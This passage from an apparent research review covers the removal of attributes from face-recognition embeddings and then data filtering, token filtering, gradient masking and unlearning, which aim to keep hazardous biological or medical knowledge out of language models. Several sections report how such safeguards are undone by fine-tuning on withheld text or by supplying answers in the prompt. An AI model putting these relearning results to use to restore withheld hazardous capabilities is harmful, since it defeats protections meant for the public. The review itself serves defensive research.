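The embeddings satisfy the guarantee without any erasure, yet a probe that multiplies the two numbers recovers the attribute perfectly. Nullspace projection also fails, because its classifier finds no useful direction to delete.

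Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers only loss, so a line placed by hand can still classify somewhat more than half of these points correctly.

### Attributes that survive within groups

The guarantee also applies only to the embeddings used to fit the eraser, and only to that population as a whole. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, but doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so the diagnosis alone is strong evidence of whether the patient had one.

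He and colleagues proved that a linear eraser cannot hide the tube both in the whole population and among patients with the same diagnosis, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the diagnosis. The reason lies in how covariance splits. With *Z* for the embedding, *S* for the attribute to hide and *Y* for the diagnosis,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z,S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(Z,S\mid Y)\right] + \mathrm{Cov}\left(\mathbb{E}[Z\mid Y],\,\mathbb{E}[S\mid Y]\right)$$

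If the eraser works within each diagnosis, the first term on the right is zero. The second term is zero only if tubes are equally common in both groups of patients, which they are not, or if the two groups have the same average embedding. If the averages were the same, no linear classifier could detect a collapsed lung.

After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on the whole set of X-rays did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis. He and colleagues found the same problem in all four image models they tested on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. They instead equalise the averages within each diagnosis, accepting that the diagnosis itself reveals the tube. This recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE.

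### Nonlinear erasure

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, the embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and they suspect that erasing it would be at least as hard as decrypting it.

Newer methods get close in practice. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, which sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the embedding and smooth functions of the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent, so if its true value were zero, no probe could recover the attribute. The method, Obliviator,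 trains a series of small encoders to lower this measure step by step while preserving everything else.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on text embeddings from BERT, with gender or race as the attribute. On three tasks, the best earlier methods left the strongest probe 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the task and on whether BERT had been fine-tuned. Obliviator brought the probes close to chance on all three tasks. But an experimenter can only estimate the measure from a sample, and the trade-off got worse when the sample was skewed.

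Erasing one attribute can greatly reduce accuracy on another. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) compared methods on BERT embeddings of the same kind of biographies that Belrose and colleagues used. When gender accuracy was down to about 56%, close to chance, profession accuracy was 56% with Obliviator, or 61% if it could use profession labels during erasure. The method that Simai and colleagues propose kept about 74% without those labels, so much of Obliviator's loss was avoidable. The loss also depends on the model that produces the embeddings. When Akbari and colleagues used profession labels on embeddings from DeepSeek, a larger language model, full erasure reduced profession accuracy only mildly.

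The newer method trains an encoder to produce an erased embedding and a decoder to rebuild the original from it. The decoder also receives the attribute, as in the information penalty of Moyer and colleagues. A separate penalty pushes the erased embedding towards independence. Simai and colleagues proved that if the decoder rebuilds the original *X* perfectly and the erased embedding *Z* is fully independent of the attribute *S*, then

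$$I(X;Z) = H(X\mid S)$$

which is the most information that any deterministic representation independent of *S* can keep.

Training does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth preserving, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation conflict when it isn't independent. Even in the ideal case, erasing the attribute removes whatever it contributed to telling people apart, which was one bit in the earlier example of 500 men and 500 women.

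### A benchmark on face templates

The loss in real face recognition is much larger than this theoretical minimum. Öztürk and colleagues compared their own method, TEMPER, with ten earlier methods and two controls that use no attribute labels, all on ArcFace embeddings. They fitted each method on VGGFace2, a collection of celebrity photos, and measured recognition mainly on another collection, IJB-C.

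To measure leakage, they trained four families of attackers on the transformed templates: logistic regression, a network with four hidden layers, nearest-neighbour voting and a support vector classifier. They recorded the highest balanced accuracy any attacker reached on people outside its training data. The gender tests used IJB-C. The ethnicity tests used RFW, where each photo is labelled African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian, so chance is 25%.

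Without any removal, the true match rate was 97.6% at a false match rate of one in a thousand. The best attacker predicted gender with 96.0% accuracy and ethnicity with 90.0%. The table gives each method's highest true match rate, at the same false match rate, with leakage at or below the limit in the column heading.

| Method | Gender, 52.5% | Gender, 60% | Ethnicity, 27.5% | Ethnicity, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
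| TEMPER | 82.4% | 94.2% | 79.6% | 95.0% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | Not reached | 79.9% |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | Not reached | 94.6% |
| Multi-IVE | 15.7% | 68.8% | 20.8% | 80.8% |
| IVE | Not reached | 79.3% | Not reached | 78.5% |
| LEACE, nullspace projection, PASS | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Control: leading principal components | 5.1% | 82.3% | 37.3% | 82.2% |
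| Control: random coordinates | 4.0% | 69.1% | 31.5% | 79.0% |

FaRM, which was designed for text, spreads out the embeddings within each attribute group. PE-MIU shuffles blocks of the template. IVE deletes the coordinates that best predict the attribute, and Multi-IVE does the same with principal components, the directions along which embeddings vary most. The other three methods, PFRNet, DVPF and SensitiveNets, did badly. When gender leakage was near chance, DVPF kept a true match rate of 8.2% and PFRNet less than 0.1%. SensitiveNets never reduced gender leakage to near chance.

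LEACE hid gender only from the linear classifier, which is all its theorem guarantees. Logistic regression's accuracy on gender fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, but the neural network's went from 95.8% to 96.0%. PASS, the method with several adversaries, had seemed to reduce gender accuracy to 73.7% in its original test. In this study, the best attacker still predicted gender with 91.0% accuracy at the lowest-leakage setting of PASS that kept a usable true match rate. The two studies used different embeddings and photos, but the result supports the suspicion that the original test was too easy.

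TEMPER is a linear map that reduces 512 numbers to as few as 12. It starts from the leading principal components, which already separate people well. Training then makes an auxiliary classifier as uncertain as possible about the attribute, the same objective Roy and Boddeti used for their adversary. Another term in the loss keeps the similarity between two photos of the same person close to its original value. With one setting, adding this term raised the true match rate from 70.9% to 84.0% and slightly lowered leakage.

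Plain dimension reduction did surprisingly well. Keeping only the 22 leading principal components cut gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, with a true match rate of 82.3%. Leakage and match rate were 70.7% and 92.0% with 42 components, and 93.4% and 97.0% with 128. At gender leakage levels between 54.6% and 91.0%, the two controls did better than DVPF, IVE, Multi-IVE and PASS at almost every setting, although those methods had attribute labels. At 22 dimensions, more than 80% of TEMPER's reduction in leakage came from having fewer dimensions.

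Dimension reduction without labels can bring gender leakage down to 52.5%, close to chance, but only by discarding so many dimensions that the true match rate falls to 5.1%. TEMPER's training makes the most difference at this level of leakage. Even so, with a true match rate of 82.4%, the system rejects 17.6% of same-person pairs, compared with 2.4% when gender information is not removed.

A low leakage score can also mean that a method has ruined the templates. At one setting of DVPF, template pairs from the same person and from different people both had an average similarity of 0.995. Because the templates were almost identical, gender prediction was near chance and the system could no longer recognise anyone.

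The comparison favours TEMPER because Öztürk and colleagues selected each method's best settings on the test data and tried more than 30 settings of TEMPER for each attribute, compared with 15 of FaRM and six of PASS. TEMPER's lead also narrowed against stronger attackers, which trained on half of the test people and predicted the attributes of the other half. Every TEMPER setting examined for ethnicity then leaked more than 27.5%, and leakage from one setting rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. For gender, leakage from one of the settings near chance stayed there, while leakage from another rose to 53.6%.

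PE-MIU shuffles blocks of the template but removes no information, so an attacker who works out the order of the blocks can undo the protection. With larger blocks, this attack brought leakage to within 11 percentage points of that from unprotected templates.

### Errors for different groups

Without attribute removal, the false match rate among women was nearly twice that among men at the same threshold. Öztürk and colleagues measure such gaps with the Gini index, which is 0 when all groups have the same rate. At a TEMPER setting with 57.0% gender leakage, the index for false match rates fell from 0.29 to 0.04. For the four ethnic groups, it fell from 0.30 to 0.12 at a setting with 36.2% leakage.

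One plausible reason is that embeddings that encode gender separate men from women, so most false matches are between people of the same gender. When the embeddings no longer encode gender, more of the false matches allowed by the threshold are between a man and a woman. False match rates did fall within every group.

Removal made false matches more equal across groups, but every group had more false non-matches than before. Women still had more false non-matches than men, at 7.8% against 4.5%.

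### Encryption

Encryption takes a different approach. It leaves the attribute in the template and stops anyone without a key from reading it. Ordinary encryption would also stop a server from comparing templates, but fully homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate with encrypted numbers. For a function *f*, such as the similarity between two embeddings, there is a corresponding operation *g* on the encrypted versions:

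$$\mathrm{Dec}\big(g(\mathrm{Enc}(x),\mathrm{Enc}(y))\big) = f(x,y)$$

Anyone with the public key can encrypt, and the server can carry out *g*, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt the result.

*Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2025) compares this with three other kinds of protection. The first, template protection, transforms an embedding so that an attacker cannot easily reconstruct the face or link the person's templates across systems. The paper's main example is PolyProtect, which combines the embedding's numbers in polynomials that differ from user to user. The second compresses embeddings to 64 numbers, and the third, tested separately, adds random noise of the kind used in differential privacy. The table shows results for ArcFace on CelebSet, a dataset of 80 people.

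| Protection | Correct identification | Gender accuracy | Gender AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.1% | 0.99 |
| PolyProtect | 99.4% | 97.4% | 0.99 |
| Compression | 97.9% | 98.0% | 0.99 |
| Noise | 1.3% | 49.5% | 0.47 |
| Compression and encryption | 97.8% | 52.2% | 0.50 |

Noise hid gender but also reduced identification to chance level among 80 people. Only encryption hid the attributes while preserving recognition, and it did so with both encoders and on both photo collections. AUC scores for gender, age and ethnicity stayed below 0.55 for encrypted templates. Two other template protection schemes, including PE-MIU's block shuffling, left gender readable.

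The test of the encrypted templates was very weak, however. Kaushik and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the characters of the encrypted text, and any sound modern cipher would defeat such an attack. The real evidence for the protection is the mathematical problem an attacker would have to solve to break the encryption. Some of the accuracy scores also exaggerate the benefit, so the AUC scores are a better guide. Accuracy on ethnicity fell to 8% for encrypted templates, but about 80% of the photos are labeled "White", so always giving that answer would be right far more often.

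Encryption is also slow. The scheme handles only addition and multiplication, so Kaushik and colleagues had to replace part of the similarity formula with a polynomial. Calculating the similarity took about 9.5 seconds for embeddings of 512 numbers and 1.1 seconds for embeddings of 64. Compressing the embeddings mainly improved speed and did little for privacy.

### What the key holder can still compute

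Whoever holds the secret key can decrypt a template and run any probe on it, as successfully as on an unprotected one. A server could also apply a gender classifier to the encrypted template, if the encryption scheme supports the necessary arithmetic, and the key holder would then need to decrypt only the result. Encryption therefore protects people from a thief or a server without the key, but not from an operator that has it.

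Kaushik and colleagues add PolyProtect to the encrypted templates in case the key leaks. This may make it harder to reconstruct a face, but their results give little reason to expect it to hide gender. A classifier predicted gender with 97.4% accuracy from unencrypted PolyProtect templates.

Some systems use no secret key and instead transform a photo on the user's device. They aim to let a server recognise the person without being able to reconstruct the face. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *FaceLinkGen*, re-evaluated three such systems and found that all three leaked identity. Their attack converted protected templates into ordinary face embeddings and used those to generate faces that commercial recognition services usually matched to the original person. Gender, age and skin colour remained visible in the generated faces.

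Earlier tests had suggested that two of the three systems resisted reconstruction. Guo and colleagues found that the attacking networks in those tests were poorly trained, and the same kind of attack succeeded with better training. The third system resisted that attack but not the conversion into embeddings. If a template without a key is useful for recognition, anyone who can run the system can try to learn what makes it useful.

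### The legal position in Europe

European law protects some of these attributes more strongly than others. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", with exceptions such as explicit consent. Öztürk and colleagues cite this special status in explaining why templates should not reveal ethnic origin. The article also covers health data, which is relevant to voice embeddings that carry signs of illness. Gender and age are not listed, although they are still personal data. Biometric data used to identify a person uniquely are listed, so the article still covers a face recognition template after ethnicity is removed from it.

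## Withholding training data to keep a capability out of a language model

A photograph shows roughly how old someone is, so a probe can still read age from an encoder trained only on identity. A question put to a language model, however, usually doesn't contain its own answer. If a model correctly names the capital of Mongolia, the answer came from its weights, which were learned from the training text.

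The data processing inequality makes this exact. Let *F* be a fact, *P* the prompt, *D* the training data and *A* the model's answer. Apart from random numbers that have nothing to do with the fact, the answer depends only on the prompt and the data, so

$$I(F;A) \le I(F;P,D)$$

If neither the prompt nor the training data carries information about the fact, a model can only guess, however large it is. This limit gives no protection with a face encoder, regardless of its training data, because the photo it receives as input already carries information about the person's age. The limit can be useful for a language model, but removing every document that states a fact doesn't remove all the information about it if the model can work the fact out from the remaining documents.

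### Why the data matter more than the objective

A language model's objective is as narrow in form as a face encoder's. The model reads a text and, at each step, predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a text of *T* tokens the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The formula for next-token loss has no term for medicine, law or French, but learning any of them lowers the loss if the training text contains them. Every subject in the text is therefore relevant to the task. In face recognition, by contrast, glasses are irrelevant, and an engineer can at least try to penalise an encoder for recording them. Developers who want to keep a subject out of a language model instead remove documents or passages about it before training. This is called data filtering, and the removed subject is called the withheld domain.

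Withholding training data fails for face encoders. Song and Shmatikov's networks, trained on faces of a single race, still revealed the race of people in new photos, because the photos themselves contained that information.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest open test of filtering. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological threats. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that uses non-hazardous questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

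The filter had two stages. The first was a text search for key terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the withheld topics. This search passed more than 90% of the training documents because they contained too few of the terms. The second was a classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, that determined which of the remaining documents to keep. Because the classifier processed so few documents, it used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

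O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The stronger one skipped the classifier and discarded every document the term search caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weaker one used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%. Much of the discarded text was harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the classifier's precision at 44% when it catches 98% of the target documents, so more than half of the documents it flags are false positives.

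The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. The full WMDP-Bio test could hardly show a difference between them, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right and the unfiltered model had trained only until it reached 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also used a separate version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never saw the choices side by side. Instead, they scored the probability it assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models performed at chance on this harder version.

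The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the finished models on 305 million tokens of text about the withheld topics, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than any alternative in the study, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within several hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous text.

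O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering gave no protection when the prompt supplied the information. The team placed a scientific abstract containing the answer before each of 1,000 new questions, and the filtered models answered well. This is consistent with the inequality above, because the information is now in *P*. This weakness also matters for any model that can search the web. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, so the two methods cover different weaknesses, but no combination withstood further training and a supplied abstract together.

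The team also rewrote the withheld documents to be false and trained filtered models on the false versions, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn later. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' test scores. The team suspects that text resembling biology writing helped the models guess what a right answer looks like.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

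Filtering whole documents is imprecise, since a news story can contain one sentence of medicine and half of a medical page can be small talk. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. Because their models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous skill, they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving biology, a neighbouring subject.

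To label tokens, the researchers used a larger language model and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal state into thousands of separate features, and identified about 600 features related to medicine. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a classifier that needed far less compute to imitate these labels. It found medical tokens in 77% of documents. A classifier for whole documents marked 18% of them as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering by document therefore removes a lot of ordinary text and still lets scattered medical sentences through.

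Rathi and Radford tried two ways of withholding a token. Loss masking leaves the token in the model's context but provides no training signal for predicting it. Removal masks the loss and also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the token never enters the model's context.

They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computation *C* reaches a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with a smaller amount *C*₀. Then

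$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0}$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Both figures grew with model size. Under the usual rule for training language models efficiently, computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of roughly 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one of roughly 20 million. The second comparison is less certain. Rathi and Radford describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in computation, so estimating a slowdown of nearly four orders seems to require extrapolating below the smallest unfiltered model.

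Loss on text is also an indirect measure of skill, but the other tests gave consistent results. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, but did not do noticeably worse on science and humanities questions outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology. When the models answered common health questions in their own words, the token-filtered ones were right at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. For example, they wrote about low temperatures when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, and one attributed botulism to peer pressure and social media.

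The timing of the filter matters too. Starting it 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

### Recognising a subject without knowing it

Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on about two million tokens to separate medical from non-medical tokens using each model's internal states. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models, which had been trained on almost no medical text, than on the unfiltered model, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

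They then trained probes to separate two medical subfields, neurology and infectious disease. Token-filtered models still distinguished either subfield from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model did, but they were much worse at distinguishing the subfields from each other.

Similarly, someone who knows no Hungarian can recognise a page of Hungarian without being able to tell whether it is about tax or football. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models learn to distinguish tokens they have trained on from tokens they have not. A plausible mechanism is that training lowers the probability of every token that is not the right next one, so it always lowers the probability of a token that is never right. The model may therefore come to represent all such tokens alike, which would make them easy to separate from familiar words but hard to separate from each other.

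Neurology papers use different words from papers on infections, so the text contains information about the subfield, just as a photo contains information about age. A powerful enough probe could probably recover it. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the filtered model has less usable information about the subfield, because training never organized that information in a form a linear probe can use. Facts about diseases aren't in the prompt, so no probe can recover them from it. A model can therefore represent the category "medicine" quite well while containing almost no medical knowledge, and a good probe score for a topic is no evidence that a model has the corresponding skill.

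The evidence for the subfield result is weaker than for the main one because it comes only from models with 61 million parameters. The medical/non-medical gap at that size shrank in larger models, so the subfield gap might too. Document-filtered models separated the subfields better than token-filtered ones, presumably because more incidental medical words remained in their training data.

Recognising the category is enough for some purposes, such as learning to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model learned the rule badly and refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health ones.

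This seems to contradict earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity. But toxic text consists mostly of familiar words in unfamiliar combinations, so novelty is a poor indicator of toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't state it. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests requires no special facts, and removing examples of it from the training data has not reliably prevented it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

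### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Any filter misses some documents, and the model learns from whatever gets through. Localisation methods try to control where in the network this learning takes place. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the approach, and Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, in which they set aside a small part of each layer for the withheld domain, for instance 64 of 4,096 hidden units and one of 32 attention heads, and delete it after training. During training, how the network learns from each text depends on the label a classifier has given it.

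| Training text | Parameters used to predict it | Parameters it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as withheld domain | All | Only the deletable part |
| Labelled as ordinary | All except the deletable part | Only the rest |
| Not labelled with confidence | All | All |

The last row covers documents that the labelling missed. Once labelled examples have built up knowledge of the domain in the deletable part, the model also uses that part to process unlabelled texts on the same subject, so most of what it learns from them is stored there too. To check this, Shilov and colleagues measured gradients and found that texts from the withheld domain produced much stronger updates in the deletable part than ordinary texts did.

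They estimated how much withheld knowledge still escapes deletion, using a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the withheld domain. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, went unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With plain filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The share that escaped deletion fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but all of these models are very small.

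They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and withheld biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. At the same level of general performance, the model with masking predicted biology articles worse than models trained on filtered text, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Masking slowed general learning by 5 or 6%.

A developer can also keep the deletable part for vetted users and remove it for everyone else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use separate modules for this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, with experiments on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Removing a module gives roughly the model that training on filtered data would have produced, so the developer doesn't have to train a separate model for each group of users.

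These methods all need to be in place from the start of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move knowledge within models that had already been trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing ones that the router chose more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. They then trained the models further, steering hazardous text towards the new experts and letting it change only those, while ordinary text trained the old ones. After this training, they deleted the new experts.

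Deletion alone lowered Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio score only from 83.2% to 62.9%, where guessing would score 25%, so most of the knowledge was still in the old parameters. A round of ordinary unlearning then lowered the score to 32.4%. Across both steps, the score on MMLU, a collection of exams that measures general knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with more than half of the loss in biology and health subjects.

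Jin and colleagues then trained the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life sciences left out.

| Qwen3.5 on WMDP-Bio | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Unlearning only | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Removable experts, deleted after the further training | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Removable experts, deleted before the further training | 32.4% | 63.0% |

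The headline result, 42.8%, is for a developer who does the further training with the removable experts still in place and deletes them just before release. The last row is closer to the case of someone who downloads a model without those experts and trains it for their own purposes. In that row, training on text that contained no biology restored about 60% of the score that the method had removed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed no such recovery when trained on unrelated text. The comparison isn't exact, since the models and tests differ, but it fits the simplest explanation, which is that unrelated training can bring back knowledge that a model has learned and suppressed, but not knowledge it never had.

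### Training against the withheld domain

Filtering leaves the discarded documents unused. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of them to train the model in the wrong direction. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on documents from the most medical twentieth, with the sign reversed:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{medical}}$$

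Here η is the learning rate and *c*, usually 5, sets the strength of the suppression. Unlike ordinary training, which lowers the loss on its text, this step raises the loss on medical text.

Such gradient ascent tends to badly damage general ability when used on a finished model. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, it left all three models unable to do school arithmetic. It did much less harm during pretraining, possibly because the ordinary steps repair the general features that the reversed steps damage. At one billion parameters, the loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, though it harmed biology somewhat more than filtering alone did.

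Glarou and Jaggi measured how much data a model needs to learn the withheld skill. They trained each model on medical papers until it predicted new ones as well as the unfiltered model did. At one billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens and the suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The ratio was only 3 at 113 million parameters.

A twentyfold increase in the amount of text an attacker needs is an interesting result about training, but it is a weak safeguard because both amounts are small. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of one book, and two million is about twenty books. The suppressed model made up the difference with an amount of text equal to 0.01% of its pretraining data. By the end of a longer attack, it was also no better protected on medical questions than a model trained with token filtering.

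Suppression and localisation also lack a guarantee that filtering provides. If a document never enters training, the weights can't contain anything that only that document could have taught. Suppression and localisation run the text that filtering would remove through the network, and rely on the training procedure to keep the knowledge out of the parameters that remain. Only tests can show whether this worked, and a failed attempt to recover the knowledge, like a failed probe, doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent.

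### Compared with unlearning after training

Most of these studies compare filtering with the same unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU trains a finished model so that text from the unwanted domain produces internal states close to a fixed random vector, while ordinary text produces the same states as before. Right after RMU, models often do worse on the unwanted domain than models trained on filtered data. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, RMU gave a much higher loss on medical text than filtering did, but most of the difference disappeared within a few steps of further training.

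The table shows how much text on the withheld domain each model needed to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model did. Amounts are scaled within each study so that document filtering equals 1.

| Study | Unlearning (RMU) | Document filtering | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | 0.7 | 1 | Loss masking 2, token removal 9 |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | 0.15 | 1 | Stricter filter 1.1, gradient masking 1.1 |
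| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | 1.5 (on top of filtering) | 1 | Token removal 2.2, suppression 20 |

Unlearning alone did worst in both studies that tested it. Document filtering beat it narrowly in one and by a factor of more than six in the other. Gradient masking is no harder to undo than a good filter, but it works better when some of the data is mislabeled.

The absolute numbers differ far more than the ratios. The effect of document filtering lasted for 0.10 million tokens of further training in Glarou and Jaggi's test and 85 million in Shilov and colleagues', and in *Deep Ignorance* it still persisted after 305 million. Much of this difference probably comes from what each team measured. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages and tested them on medical papers. A model can quickly lower its loss on papers by picking up their style and common vocabulary, and even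 the unfiltered model had perhaps seen few of them. Shilov and colleagues tested on the same kind of Wikipedia article that their unfiltered model had trained on, so catching up required learning more content. *Deep Ignorance* tested for particular facts, where learning the style helps little. The number of tokens needed for relearning therefore means little unless the test is also given, and a quick recovery in loss doesn't show that a model has regained the facts.

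### What the laboratories filter

Filtering is already common among leading developers, but public descriptions of it are brief. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that it filters training data to reduce personal information and uses safety classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive material, such as sexual content involving minors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit or similar content, but leaves filters tailored to individual harms for later.

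Anthropic has described an experiment in filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. Its best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, reached an F1 of 0.96. Running such a large model over a whole training corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used a small model with an F1 of 0.94. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered text and the other on the full corpus. This is the right comparison, but it is expensive because each test of a filter requires training another model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this cost and the long wait for results among the main obstacles to research on training data.

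O'Brien and colleagues surveyed developers' statements in 2025 and found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering for harmful content. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they judged the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a released model lacks knowledge of a subject or was merely trained not to discuss it, unless they try to train the knowledge back in, which requires the weights.

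Some subjects may also be hard to filter even with better classifiers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of computer security, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. A filter that removed the knowledge needed to break into a program would probably also remove much of what a model needs to repair it. Medicine and biology overlap too, but Rathi and Radford could remove most of one and keep most of the other.

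## How much of a withheld skill a model learns from the rest of its training

Filtering training data keeps a fact or skill out of a language model only if the model cannot work it out from the remaining documents. Board games are convenient for measuring how much a model can work out, because a few rules determine which moves are legal and a program can check every prediction.

### Learning a board from lists of moves

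Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random games of Othello. A player captures the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line between two of their own, so one move can change many squares. The model read each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one, without ever seeing a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and only 0.01% afterwards. The error rate was 0.02% for a model trained without one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games, so memorising games cannot explain the result.

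The moves in the input determine the board, but its state has to be worked out from them. A nonlinear probe on the trained model's internal vectors got the state of a square (empty, black or white) wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes failed. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and the players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. To read the colour, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which was also the obstacle in the earlier glasses example. A linear probe that classified squares as mine, yours or empty was 99.6% accurate.

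Both teams also edited the internal vectors to change one square of the board. The model's predicted moves then fitted the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 without the edit. So the model uses its representation of the board, although late in the game it often determines the legal moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 16 million chess games between people. Linear probes identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy and separated weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy. Probes on an untrained network reached 75% and 69%, respectively. The loss has no term for skill, but knowing how good a player is helps predict the next move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello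 World Model Hypothesis*, found representations of the Othello board in seven language models. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), even a model with a single layer represents the board.

All of these models were trained on examples of every rule they learned. A developer who filters training data needs to know what happens when the examples of one rule are missing.

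### Removing one skill from the loss

The most detailed study of this question is *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, November 2026). Marosi and Antal trained models on chess, Othello, written codes for molecules, nested brackets and web text, and withheld one skill at a time.

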